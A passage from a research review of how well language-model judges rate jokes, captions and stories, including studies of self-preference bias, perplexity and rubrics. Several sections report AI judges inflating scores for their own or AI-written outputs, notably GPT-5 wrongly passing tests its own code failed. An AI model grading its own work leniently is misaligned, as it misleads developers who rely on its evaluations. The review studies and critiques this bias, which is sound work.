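| Joke by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The rank correlation with people's funniness ratings was 0.17 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude. Even these figures seem to depend partly on the serious answers, which all three models correctly rated as unfunny. Among the human answers with the most votes, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.06. The models agreed more with people on how intelligent those same answers were, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.41. Four people's ratings may be noisier for funniness than for intelligence, but Sakabe and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed.

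The judges barely separated good human jokes from bad ones. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, people's average rating would be higher for a random top-tier answer than for a random bottom-tier one about 93% of the time, compared with 55% to 59% for the judges' ratings. Sakabe and colleagues report that the judges ordered the three tiers correctly 51% to 54% of the time, which they interpret as a sign of some ability. But the average scores suggest that these figures count pairs of answers, and guessing would then be right 50% of the time.

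The judges' error was clearest on answers taken from other prompts, which people rated the least funny of all. Gemini rated them about as funny as the best answers that fit the prompt. The judges partly detected the mismatch, since GPT-4.1's average relevance score fell from 3.72 for the top answers to 2.62 for the misplaced ones. But its funniness score fell by only 0.23, while people's fell by almost 1.9.

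A likely reason is that all three judges' funniness scores correlated most strongly with their novelty scores, and an answer to the wrong prompt is bound to look novel. People's funniness ratings correlated most strongly with how relatable they found an answer. It seems that an answer only had to be unexpected for the judges to rate it as funny, while people also wanted it to make sense.

The judges also overrated AI-written jokes. People placed all of these below the human answers with average votes but above those with the fewest. GPT-4.1 and Claude rated every AI-written joke above the most popular human answers on average, and Gemini rated them almost as high. All three judges, like people, scored Gemini's jokes highest among the AI-written ones, so self-preference alone doesn't explain the high ratings. The judges may prefer text that resembles their own writing, even when another model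 wrote it.

A developer could use these judges to discard answers that aren't attempts at humor. But the judges would be little better than chance at picking the best joke from several real attempts, and if some were written by humans and others by AI, they would tend to pick the AI-written ones.

### Jokes about news headlines

Ajayi and Mitra (2026) report more favorable results in *HumorRank*, which ranks nine models by how well they write jokes. They prompted two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to compare jokes in pairs and identify features such as incongruity, wordplay or a weak punchline as they chose a winner. To check the judges, three master's students compared 90 pairs of jokes about news headlines without knowing which model had written each joke.

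Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 among the three students and 0.43 with Llama as a fourth rater. Ajayi and Mitra also tested whether two of the students' agreement with Llama differed from their agreement with each other, and found no significant difference (p = 0.81). This doesn't prove that Llama judges as well as a person, because with at most 90 pairs the test would usually miss a gap of ten percentage points.

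The alphas are also less impressive than they look. Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model. With nine equally common names, the formula expects two random votes to match one time in nine, or 11%. But each pair contains only two jokes, so two people tossing coins would match half the time. Ignoring ties, their alpha would be:

1 − 0.5 / (8/9) ≈ 0.44

That is about the level the study reports for its human raters. The exact figure depends on how often each name occurs, but an alpha near 0.4 calculated this way is possible even with almost no agreement on which joke is funnier. *HumorRank* doesn't report how often the students picked the same joke, so it is hard to tell how much they agreed.

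*HumorGen*, by the same two researchers, reports raw percentages that fit this explanation. Alpha for the judge and three people together was 0.41, but the judge matched individual votes only 52.4% of the time, and the people matched each other about 54% of the time. With two equally common labels, those rates would give an alpha of about 0.07.

The judge in *HumorGen* agreed slightly more often with the majority of the three people, on 58.3% of the 60 pairs. Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but the margin of error is about 12 points, so the result is compatible with guessing. If opinion on each pair did split 65 to 35, a judge that always picked the more popular joke would match the majority of three people about 72% of the time. Sixty pairs are too few to show whether the judge captured any of this shared taste.

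The two judges in *HumorRank* agreed much more clearly. They picked the same winner in 82.9% of 25,200 comparisons and ranked the nine models similarly. As with Cards Against Humanity, agreement between models doesn't show that people would agree with them. Some of the nine models also had very different win rates. When Llama judged headline jokes, GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons and the small Qwen 2.5 7B won under 7%.

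Ajayi and Mitra chose pairwise judging after several scoring methods had failed. When they had a judge rate jokes on four aspects of humor and combined the ratings into a score out of 100, 88.5% of jokes received exactly 70. For 31% of headlines, every joke got the same score. On a simpler scale from 1 to 20, 83% of scores fell between 13 and 16. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave most plot summaries similar scores, but its averages still separated human plots from AI plots. Many of the jokes, by contrast, could not be ranked because their scores were tied.

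They also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as pairwise judges on five headlines and rejected both for favoring their own jokes. Each picked its own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one. For GPT-5 this is weak evidence of bias, because Llama also picked GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time. The evidence against Gemini is stronger, because Llama picked its jokes only 63% of the time. The leaderboard may therefore have excluded a good judge in GPT-5, and nobody compared GPT-5's verdicts with people's.

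### New Yorker captions, before and after training

Early tests of whether models can recognize humor gave modest results. In *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025), 11 people and several older models picked out the funny lines in transcripts of stand-up comedy. On average, people and models agreed 59.9% of the time, not corrected for chance. In research from 2023 and 2024, versions of GPT-4 picked the better of two New Yorker cartoon captions about 67% of the time, even when one ranked in the top 10 and the other around 1,000th.

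Zhou and colleagues set out to improve on that figure in February 2025. They used 279 cartoons for training and 100 for testing. The models read a description of each cartoon instead of seeing it, so they first corrected the descriptions. GPT-4o had written many of them, and 89 contained errors. One described a turtle facing a snake, when the cartoon showed a snake swallowing an animal. With corrected descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70% to 73%.

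Next, the researchers gave GPT-4o explanations of why each caption might be funny. Explanations by o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, raised accuracy to 76%. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%. The researchers also told the models to judge as a particular kind of person, such as a lawyer or a literature student. The best of the nine personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3 points. Telling it to judge as Bob Mankoff, the cartoon editor who created the contest, made no difference.

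Training on human choices had the largest effect. Zhou and colleagues made 20 pairs of captions from each training cartoon (5,580 in total) and trained GPT-4o to pick the higher-ranked caption in each pair. Half the pairs were the easy kind, and the other half compared captions ranked 30–39 with captions ranked 300–309.

| Judge | Top 10 against 1000–1009 | 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 51.8% | 50.6% |
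| o3-mini | 60.7% | 53.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1 | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, trained without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, trained with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert (Mankoff) | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The size of the gain from training is uncertain. The table lists untrained GPT-4o at 67.3%, supposedly with the best persona and o1-preview's explanations, but the paper's earlier experiments with the same aids gave about 76%. Training therefore added between 6 and 15 points. The paper also states in one place that the trained model beat the best expert, but its own numbers contradict this.

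Near-expert accuracy here means that the model agreed with the contest's voters nearly as often as the experts did. The model had learned to predict how those voters would rank captions, while the experts picked the caption they found funnier. Mankoff's disagreements with the voters counted as errors, though he may simply have had different taste. The conditions also differed, since the experts saw the actual cartoons and most judged only 50 pairs of each kind.

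The training set was small, but its labels were unusually good because each caption's rank combined many people's votes, which averages out much of the disagreement between individuals. The conventional model trained on 84,110 rounds of Cards Against Humanity had far more examples, but each recorded only one player's choice. That model was also much weaker than GPT-4o, so its 20% doesn't show how well a trained language model could predict those players' choices.

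Models could explain these jokes better than they could rank them. A humor expert found that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured what was funny about a cartoon, yet the full o1 model picked the better caption only 69% of the time. Model judges also seem good at checking such explanations. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored explanations of jokes for accuracy and completeness. Its agreement with a human evaluator, measured by alpha, was 0.57 for accuracy and 0.52 for completeness, nearly the same as the 0.57 and 0.55 between human raters. Unlike the correctness of a pun's explanation, a caption's rank depends partly on how much voters enjoyed it.

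Zhou and colleagues tested their trained judge only on more cartoons from the same contest. The classifier that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit stories did much worse on writing from other sources, and the same could happen with jokes. New Yorker voters and Cards Against Humanity players probably enjoy different kinds of humor, so a judge trained on one audience's votes would need new testing, and perhaps new training, before anyone used it for the other.

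## Why judges favor writing that resembles a model's

All three judges in the oogiri study overrated AI-written jokes, even when a different model had written them. Researchers often call such errors self-preference, but strictly the term means that a judge rates its own output higher than people or other independent judges do. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) adds the condition that human annotators consider the texts equally good, because otherwise the judge may be right to prefer its own.

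Researchers also use the term "self-preference" for two other preferences. A judge may favor the style that most chatbots share, whichever model wrote the text. It may also favor text that it finds predictable, even if a person wrote it. All three preferences are hard to separate, because a model's own writing usually has the typical AI style and is easy for that model to predict. But they call for different remedies. Using another company's model as the judge would prevent a model from grading its own work, but wouldn't help if both models favor the chatbot style.

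The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the text has N tokens and the model gave probability p_i to the i-th one, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Text that is familiar to a model has low perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

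A judge may also favor models from its own family, such as a larger version of itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this separately by never letting a judge score its own output.

### Telling bias from deserved praise

A strong model that picks its own answers over a weak model's may be judging correctly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as a formula for the probability that a judge picks its own answer:

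P(own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias toward its own answer, and σ is the logistic function. A judge's win rate for its own answers depends on both δ and b. To separate them, the researchers estimated the win rate an unbiased judge would give and subtracted it.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own answers relative to the panel, although it looked mildly biased toward them when compared with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

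This method depends on the panel's judgment, which agreed with people's 74% of the time on 100 pairs that both judged. A panel of models also can't reveal a preference that all models share, such as one for chatbot style. Detecting that preference requires either human scores for the same texts or a question whose answer a program can check.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers. Stronger models picked their own answers more often, but much of the time those answers really were better. Judges mainly favored their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at answering.

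Even then, the cause may be confusion rather than favoritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, so it will sometimes guess and pick its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used a matched control group to measure how often a judge would make the same mistake with another model's wrong answers. It reproduced the experiments of four well-known papers on self-preference. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the effect. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

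Most writing tasks have no checkable answer, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each of the 20 models picked its own answer regardless of which answer came first, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by two other models.

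Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference. It picked its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, picking its own in both orders 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

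Yang and colleagues' baseline doesn't seem to remove general preferences for a style, though they say it does. By their definition, each pair of outside answers counts once in each direction, so the baseline is half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. It corrects only for position bias. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them would still appear to favor itself. The results by type of task also contain an error. One Qwen3 model has a bias of 0.124 overall but between 0.336 and 0.540 on the three kinds of task that make up 86% of the requests. Even the lowest possible score on the rest couldn't bring the overall figure down to 0.124.

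*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November 2026, found more consistent self-preference. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it. On child safety, however, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient toward their own model family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it judged alone, which also agreed least with human labels.

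### Human and AI stories rated blind

Unlike these studies, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) had people and a judge score human and AI writing side by side. It used 200 short stories, 100 of them human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) each wrote 20 of the others, using different prompts from the same forum.

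A total of 115 people gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story, without knowing who had written what. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, did the same, also without authorship information, rating each quality in a separate conversation so that one score wouldn't influence the next.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
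|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
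| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

People's ratings of the two sets differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and both favored the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them. Averaged over the 11 qualities, the judge scored the AI stories 0.40 points higher, while people scored them 0.14 points higher.

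The result for overall creativity is less clear. The judge put the AI stories ahead by 0.10 points, and people by 0.11. The judge made very few distinctions between stories. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90, so roughly 70 or more of the 100 must have received a perfect score, even if each of the others lost only a third of a point. The preference for AI writing is much clearer on novelty, where the judge put the AI stories ahead by 0.70 points and people by 0.15.

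The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories. Its rank correlation with people (Kendall's τ) was 0.01 on surprise, 0.23 on creativity and 0.31 on elaboration, the highest for any quality. Elaboration depends partly on how much detail a story contains. With so few ratings per story, the human averages are noisy, which lowers every correlation. But readers rated surprise and elaboration equally often, so the number of ratings can't explain the difference between those two.

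Translation may also have affected the comparison. The stories were available in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 participants were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many participants probably read them in a model's wording, which could have made the human and AI stories seem more alike. If the judge read the English originals, the translation may explain part of its disagreement with the participants.

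Tutone and colleagues' results show that their judge, Llama 3.3, preferred AI-written stories in general. They call this self-preference, but Llama 3.3 didn't write any of the stories. They tested only one judge, and others may differ. When Lu and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, it gave human plot summaries higher average scores than AI ones.

### Recognizing one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favor their own text partly because they recognize it. The three models they tested could distinguish their own output from other texts more than half the time without special training, and almost perfectly with it. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own text, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion.

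Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on 12 newer judges in April 2026. Each judge checked outputs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text contains no commas. The researchers looked only at criteria that the output had failed and calculated:

ratio = (share wrongly passed in the judge's own outputs) / (share wrongly passed in unrelated models' outputs)

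A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a set of programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of the tests unrelated models' code had failed. The ratios were much lower on other tasks. On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so. On medical conversations, which the judges checked against criteria written by people, the ratios ran from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5, and five judges were stricter with their own responses than with others'. GPT-5's leniency on these conversations added over 4 points to its score on a 100-point scale, enough to change its rank among similar models.

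GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot than other models' mistakes. To check, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5's code and Claude Sonnet 4.5's code had failed, and GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to wrongly pass its own. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule out a related one, which is that GPT-5 may misunderstand a problem, write the wrong program, and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding. Claude's program could fail the same test for a reason that GPT-5 can detect, so a judge can overrate its own code even if it has no preference for it.

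The researchers also asked the nine judges with publicly available weights whether they had written each output. The table shows the ratio for a judge's own outputs, split by whether it recognized them.

| Task | Recognized as its own | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Simple instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that judges clearly favor their own outputs more when they recognize them, but this is true only for programming. On simple instructions, the difference is within the margin of error. On medical conversations, judges treated their own outputs much like anyone else's when they recognized them, and more strictly when they didn't. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a judge that thinks a program is correct might be more willing to say that it wrote the program.

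An experiment with false labels avoids this problem. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The elements were single sentences about characters, settings, events and style, so a selection contained none of the model's own wording. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

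Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but most judges also liked those selections. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. An analysis of all ten also found no significant average effect, but individual judges differed widely, so some may favor their own selections while others mark them down.

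The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, and the real source made no significant difference. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

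So a judge's belief that it wrote a text can affect the score it gives, which makes self-recognition a plausible cause of self-preference. Most judges, though, never see a label saying that a text is their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, telling judges which model had written each medical answer reduced their self-preference by about 8%. Perhaps a model's name affects judges less than the words "your own", or perhaps the judges had already recognized their answers.

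### Preferring predictable text

In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation. They found that judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text would look like self-preference even if the judge couldn't recognize its own writing.

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs and other models' outputs alike once they were equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs in the quarter most predictable to each judge, which included most of the judge's own. The self-preference ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain the effect in programming. On the other two tasks, almost no self-preference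 remained among equally predictable outputs, which is consistent with Wataoka and colleagues' explanation.

Tutone and colleagues also measured perplexity. Across all 200 stories, the judge gave less predictable stories lower scores on every quality, including originality and surprise. But this could be just because the judge preferred the AI stories, which were more predictable. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation was very weak and in the opposite direction.

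People also tended to give lower scores to the less predictable human stories. A judge that does this isn't necessarily biased, since a story can be hard to predict either because it is inventive or because it makes no sense.

### Following two models through training

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot also gives it a preference for predictable writing. A finished judge's preferences don't show where they came from, so the study used two open model families with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, for which copies from several stages of training are publicly available. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.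 OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Models from all seven stages wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family, using the average of −ln p_i, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Training made both families' writing more predictable. Zephyr's average fell 25% after supervised fine-tuning, from 2.105 to 1.581 (a drop in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9). The averages for OLMo-2's trained models were 7% to 9% lower than its base model's.

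To study judging, the researchers showed each model 200 pairs of stories by the other family and recorded the probability it gave to answering "A" or "B". They averaged the result over both orders and fitted this equation:

p = a + b × (difference in −ln p_i averages) + c × (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability that the judge picks the first story. A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held constant.

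When the question was which story was better, b went from −0.057 to −0.069 over OLMo-2's training. On a typical pair, this means the judge's preference for the more predictable story grew from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. For Zephyr, b moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076. With only ten prompts, a larger change is possible, but the researchers estimate that it is at most about 5 points, even for pairs that differ unusually widely in predictability.

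The word "creative" caused a much bigger problem. As a basic check, the researchers paired each of 60 stories with a copy with its words shuffled. The table shows how often the judges picked the intact story.

| Judge | "Which is more creative?" | "Which is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, preference optimization | 47% | 98% |
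| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference optimization | 40% | 98% |

Both base models could answer either question, but every trained model failed when asked about creativity. The trained OLMo-2 models mostly answered "A" whatever order the texts were in. Zephyr's first trained version picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this version took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Changing the prompt's format didn't help, but replacing "creative" with "better" did.

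This leaves open whether these models can usefully compare the creativity of real stories. On intact pairs, their choices varied and weren't determined by order alone, but nobody rated those stories for creativity, so there is no evidence that the choices were good. Training also made the judges more likely to call longer stories creative and increased the effect of order on their answers. None of the models could reliably tell when a story had been written for a different prompt, and the larger judges in the oogiri study had the same weakness to some extent.

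### Why the two story studies can both be right

Tutone and colleagues found a judge that strongly favored AI stories, while Nik Khah and Bahreini found almost no increase in judges' preference for predictable stories. These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Tutone and colleagues compared AI stories with human ones, which can differ in grammar, structure, subject and tone as well as predictability, so a judge could prefer the AI stories for any of these reasons. Nik Khah and Bahreini used only model-written stories, so they couldn't have detected a preference for AI writing over human writing.

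They also measured how much the preference changed during training, not its total strength. OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories, and a judge can have a strong preference that later training doesn't increase. Their judges were much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and picked between two stories instead of scoring them one at a time.

Neither study shows how a judge would choose between two equally good stories that differ only in predictability. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment, the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so the results can't distinguish a judge that dislikes predictable stories from one that likes stories from later stages. They tried to build better pairs with Zephyr. Asking it for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Increasing the randomness of its word choices did, but it also introduced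 contradictions, such as a river that appears on a map and is later missing from it.

The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing how they had been made, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge with the same preference might be right about those pairs. Human-written stories that readers rate as both good and surprising would make a better test.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

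Developers can easily hide the author's name, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest that they should at least avoid telling a judge that a text is its own. But a judge can still recognize its own writing. To prevent this, Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in one style. This reduced the self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2, and the 70B version's from 3.3 to 1.4.

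Disguising the text more thoroughly doesn't always help. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that small wording changes made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers. When they removed more of the stylistic differences, the self-preference came back. They attribute this to a judge's ability to also recognize its own answer by the opinion it expresses. For literary writing, this approach has a more basic flaw, because rewriting two stories in the same style removes much of what the judge is supposed to assess.

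Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The average reduction for the other three must have been about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The method probably works less well for fiction, since the five criteria don't cover humor, voice or surprise.

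Written criteria alone don't eliminate this bias. Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed less self-preference when using yes-or-no criteria than when comparing pairs, but about as much as when giving a single overall score. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces judges' self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. But when Yang and colleagues asked judges to explain their reasoning first, self-preference sometimes rose slightly. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from giving GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning effort on simple instructions.

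A large model may be a better judge than a small one. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. But some of that difference may reflect the small model's inability to judge anything, and Yang and colleagues found strong self-preference in several large models.

Developers can also combine judges from different companies. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models, GPT-5's code still benefited, but the ratio fell from 20 to about 4. The vote didn't clearly reduce self-preference on simple instructions, where there was less to begin with. The five judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Their verdicts agreed more than chance would predict even on criteria that every model's output had failed, so they were wrongly passing some of the same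 outputs.

Taking a majority vote among judges can't correct a preference that most of them share. The Llama judge that gave perfect scores to AI stories had written none of them, so barring judges from grading their own work would not have changed those scores. A developer who wants to compare human and AI fiction needs people to score a sample of both, to measure how much more the judge favors AI writing than they do.

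## Why written criteria help with safety more than with taste

Language models generally agree with people more about safety than about stories or jokes, and one possible reason is that people can write down a safety standard. A company can list the content it considers unsafe and put the list in the prompt. Readers who agree that one story is better than another may not be able to state the standard they share, in which case the model has no explicit standard to apply.

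If this hypothesis is right, adding a rubric should help more with safety than with other questions. When people share a taste they can't put into words, a model trained on their choices should also predict new choices better than any list of written criteria.

### Rubrics compared with reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with reasoning on RewardBench, the older benchmark on which reward models reach about 95%. Three small Qwen 3 models judged each pair of responses with a plain prompt, with a rubric added, and in thinking mode, which makes them reason at length before the verdict. Every pair appeared in both orders.

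| Model and task | Plain prompt | With rubric | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, safety | 71.6% | 84.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, difficult chat | 46.6% | 49.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, reasoning | 65.8% | 63.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, safety | 47.8% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

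The two larger models judged safety better with the rubric than with thinking, but did worse with it on everything else. The smallest model did worse than chance on safety in all three conditions, and the rubric lowered its score further, so the paper's claim that rubrics work best on safety at every model size is wrong.

Jayarao and colleagues' explanation for the result is that safety verdicts follow a policy, which their rubrics turned into a checklist. The rubrics described a correct refusal, penalized replies that amplified harmful content, and warned against refusing harmless requests.

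The rubrics may also have revealed part of the answer. RewardBench puts requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless requests that it should answer in separate groups, and the researchers wrote a different rubric for each group. Where the refusal is always the correct choice, the rubric could simply be to prefer refusals. Using one policy for both kinds of request would be a fairer test.

Larger judges may also gain less from written criteria, since removing the policy from the prompt lowered the judges' scores in Alloula and colleagues' tests by only about two points. RewardBench has no fiction or jokes, but the retest by Chen and colleagues fits the same pattern, because rubrics added 16 points on research reports and almost nothing on creative writing.

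### Splitting a preference into parts

A rubric can fail because its author chose the wrong criteria, so a few failed rubrics don't show that a taste can't be put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the best criteria they could find and compared them with a model trained directly on people's choices.

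They gathered 2.8 million texts that people had already judged in ordinary life, with 317 million recorded votes and decisions. The texts come from coding, math, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. In each of 42 tasks, a model predicts one kind of decision, such as whether a joke on Reddit got many upvotes or whether a conference accepted a paper. The main results come from 28 of these tasks, for which the researchers could train every model they needed.

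They treat a preference as a sum:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + unstated part + noise

To measure the verifiable part, researchers wrote programs that check each text. A program can check whether a code change makes a failing test pass, or estimate a story's shape from its paragraphs and its use of action verbs. A model then learns from people's decisions how to combine the results into a prediction.

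To capture the part of people's judgments that can be put into words, the researchers added written criteria, such as whether a joke misdirects the reader before the punchline. Language models generated many of these from texts that people had liked and disliked, and more from texts that the existing criteria got wrong. A judge model, mainly Gemma 4 31B, scored every text on every criterion. Training on people's decisions again set the weight of each score.

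Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the texts, both with and without the criterion scores, and used the better version. This full model can learn any pattern in the wording, including unnamed ones. The unstated part is whatever the full model predicts beyond what the criteria predict.

The researchers scored all three by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

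share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories from r/WritingPrompts, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria achieved 57% of the full model's gain (0.165 / 0.292). The other 43% is the articulability gap.

That gap would mean little if the search for criteria had stopped too early. To check, the researchers used capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria that earlier rounds found, few are left to find. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

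### How much the criteria capture

Spangher and colleagues report that people's preferences are at least 85% articulable in coding, math, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. These figures appear to be averages for each field. The reported scores average about 61% for peer review, 67% for creative writing and 83% for humor.

Humor is therefore much closer to journalism, at about 85%, than to fiction. The researchers had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The table shows AUC for some of the tasks.

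| What people decided | Programs only | With written criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a joke (r/Jokes moderators) | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 96% |
| Picking the best joke tweets (staff of a comedy show) | 0.569 | 0.703 | 0.732 | 88% |
| Upvoting a joke (r/Jokes) | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
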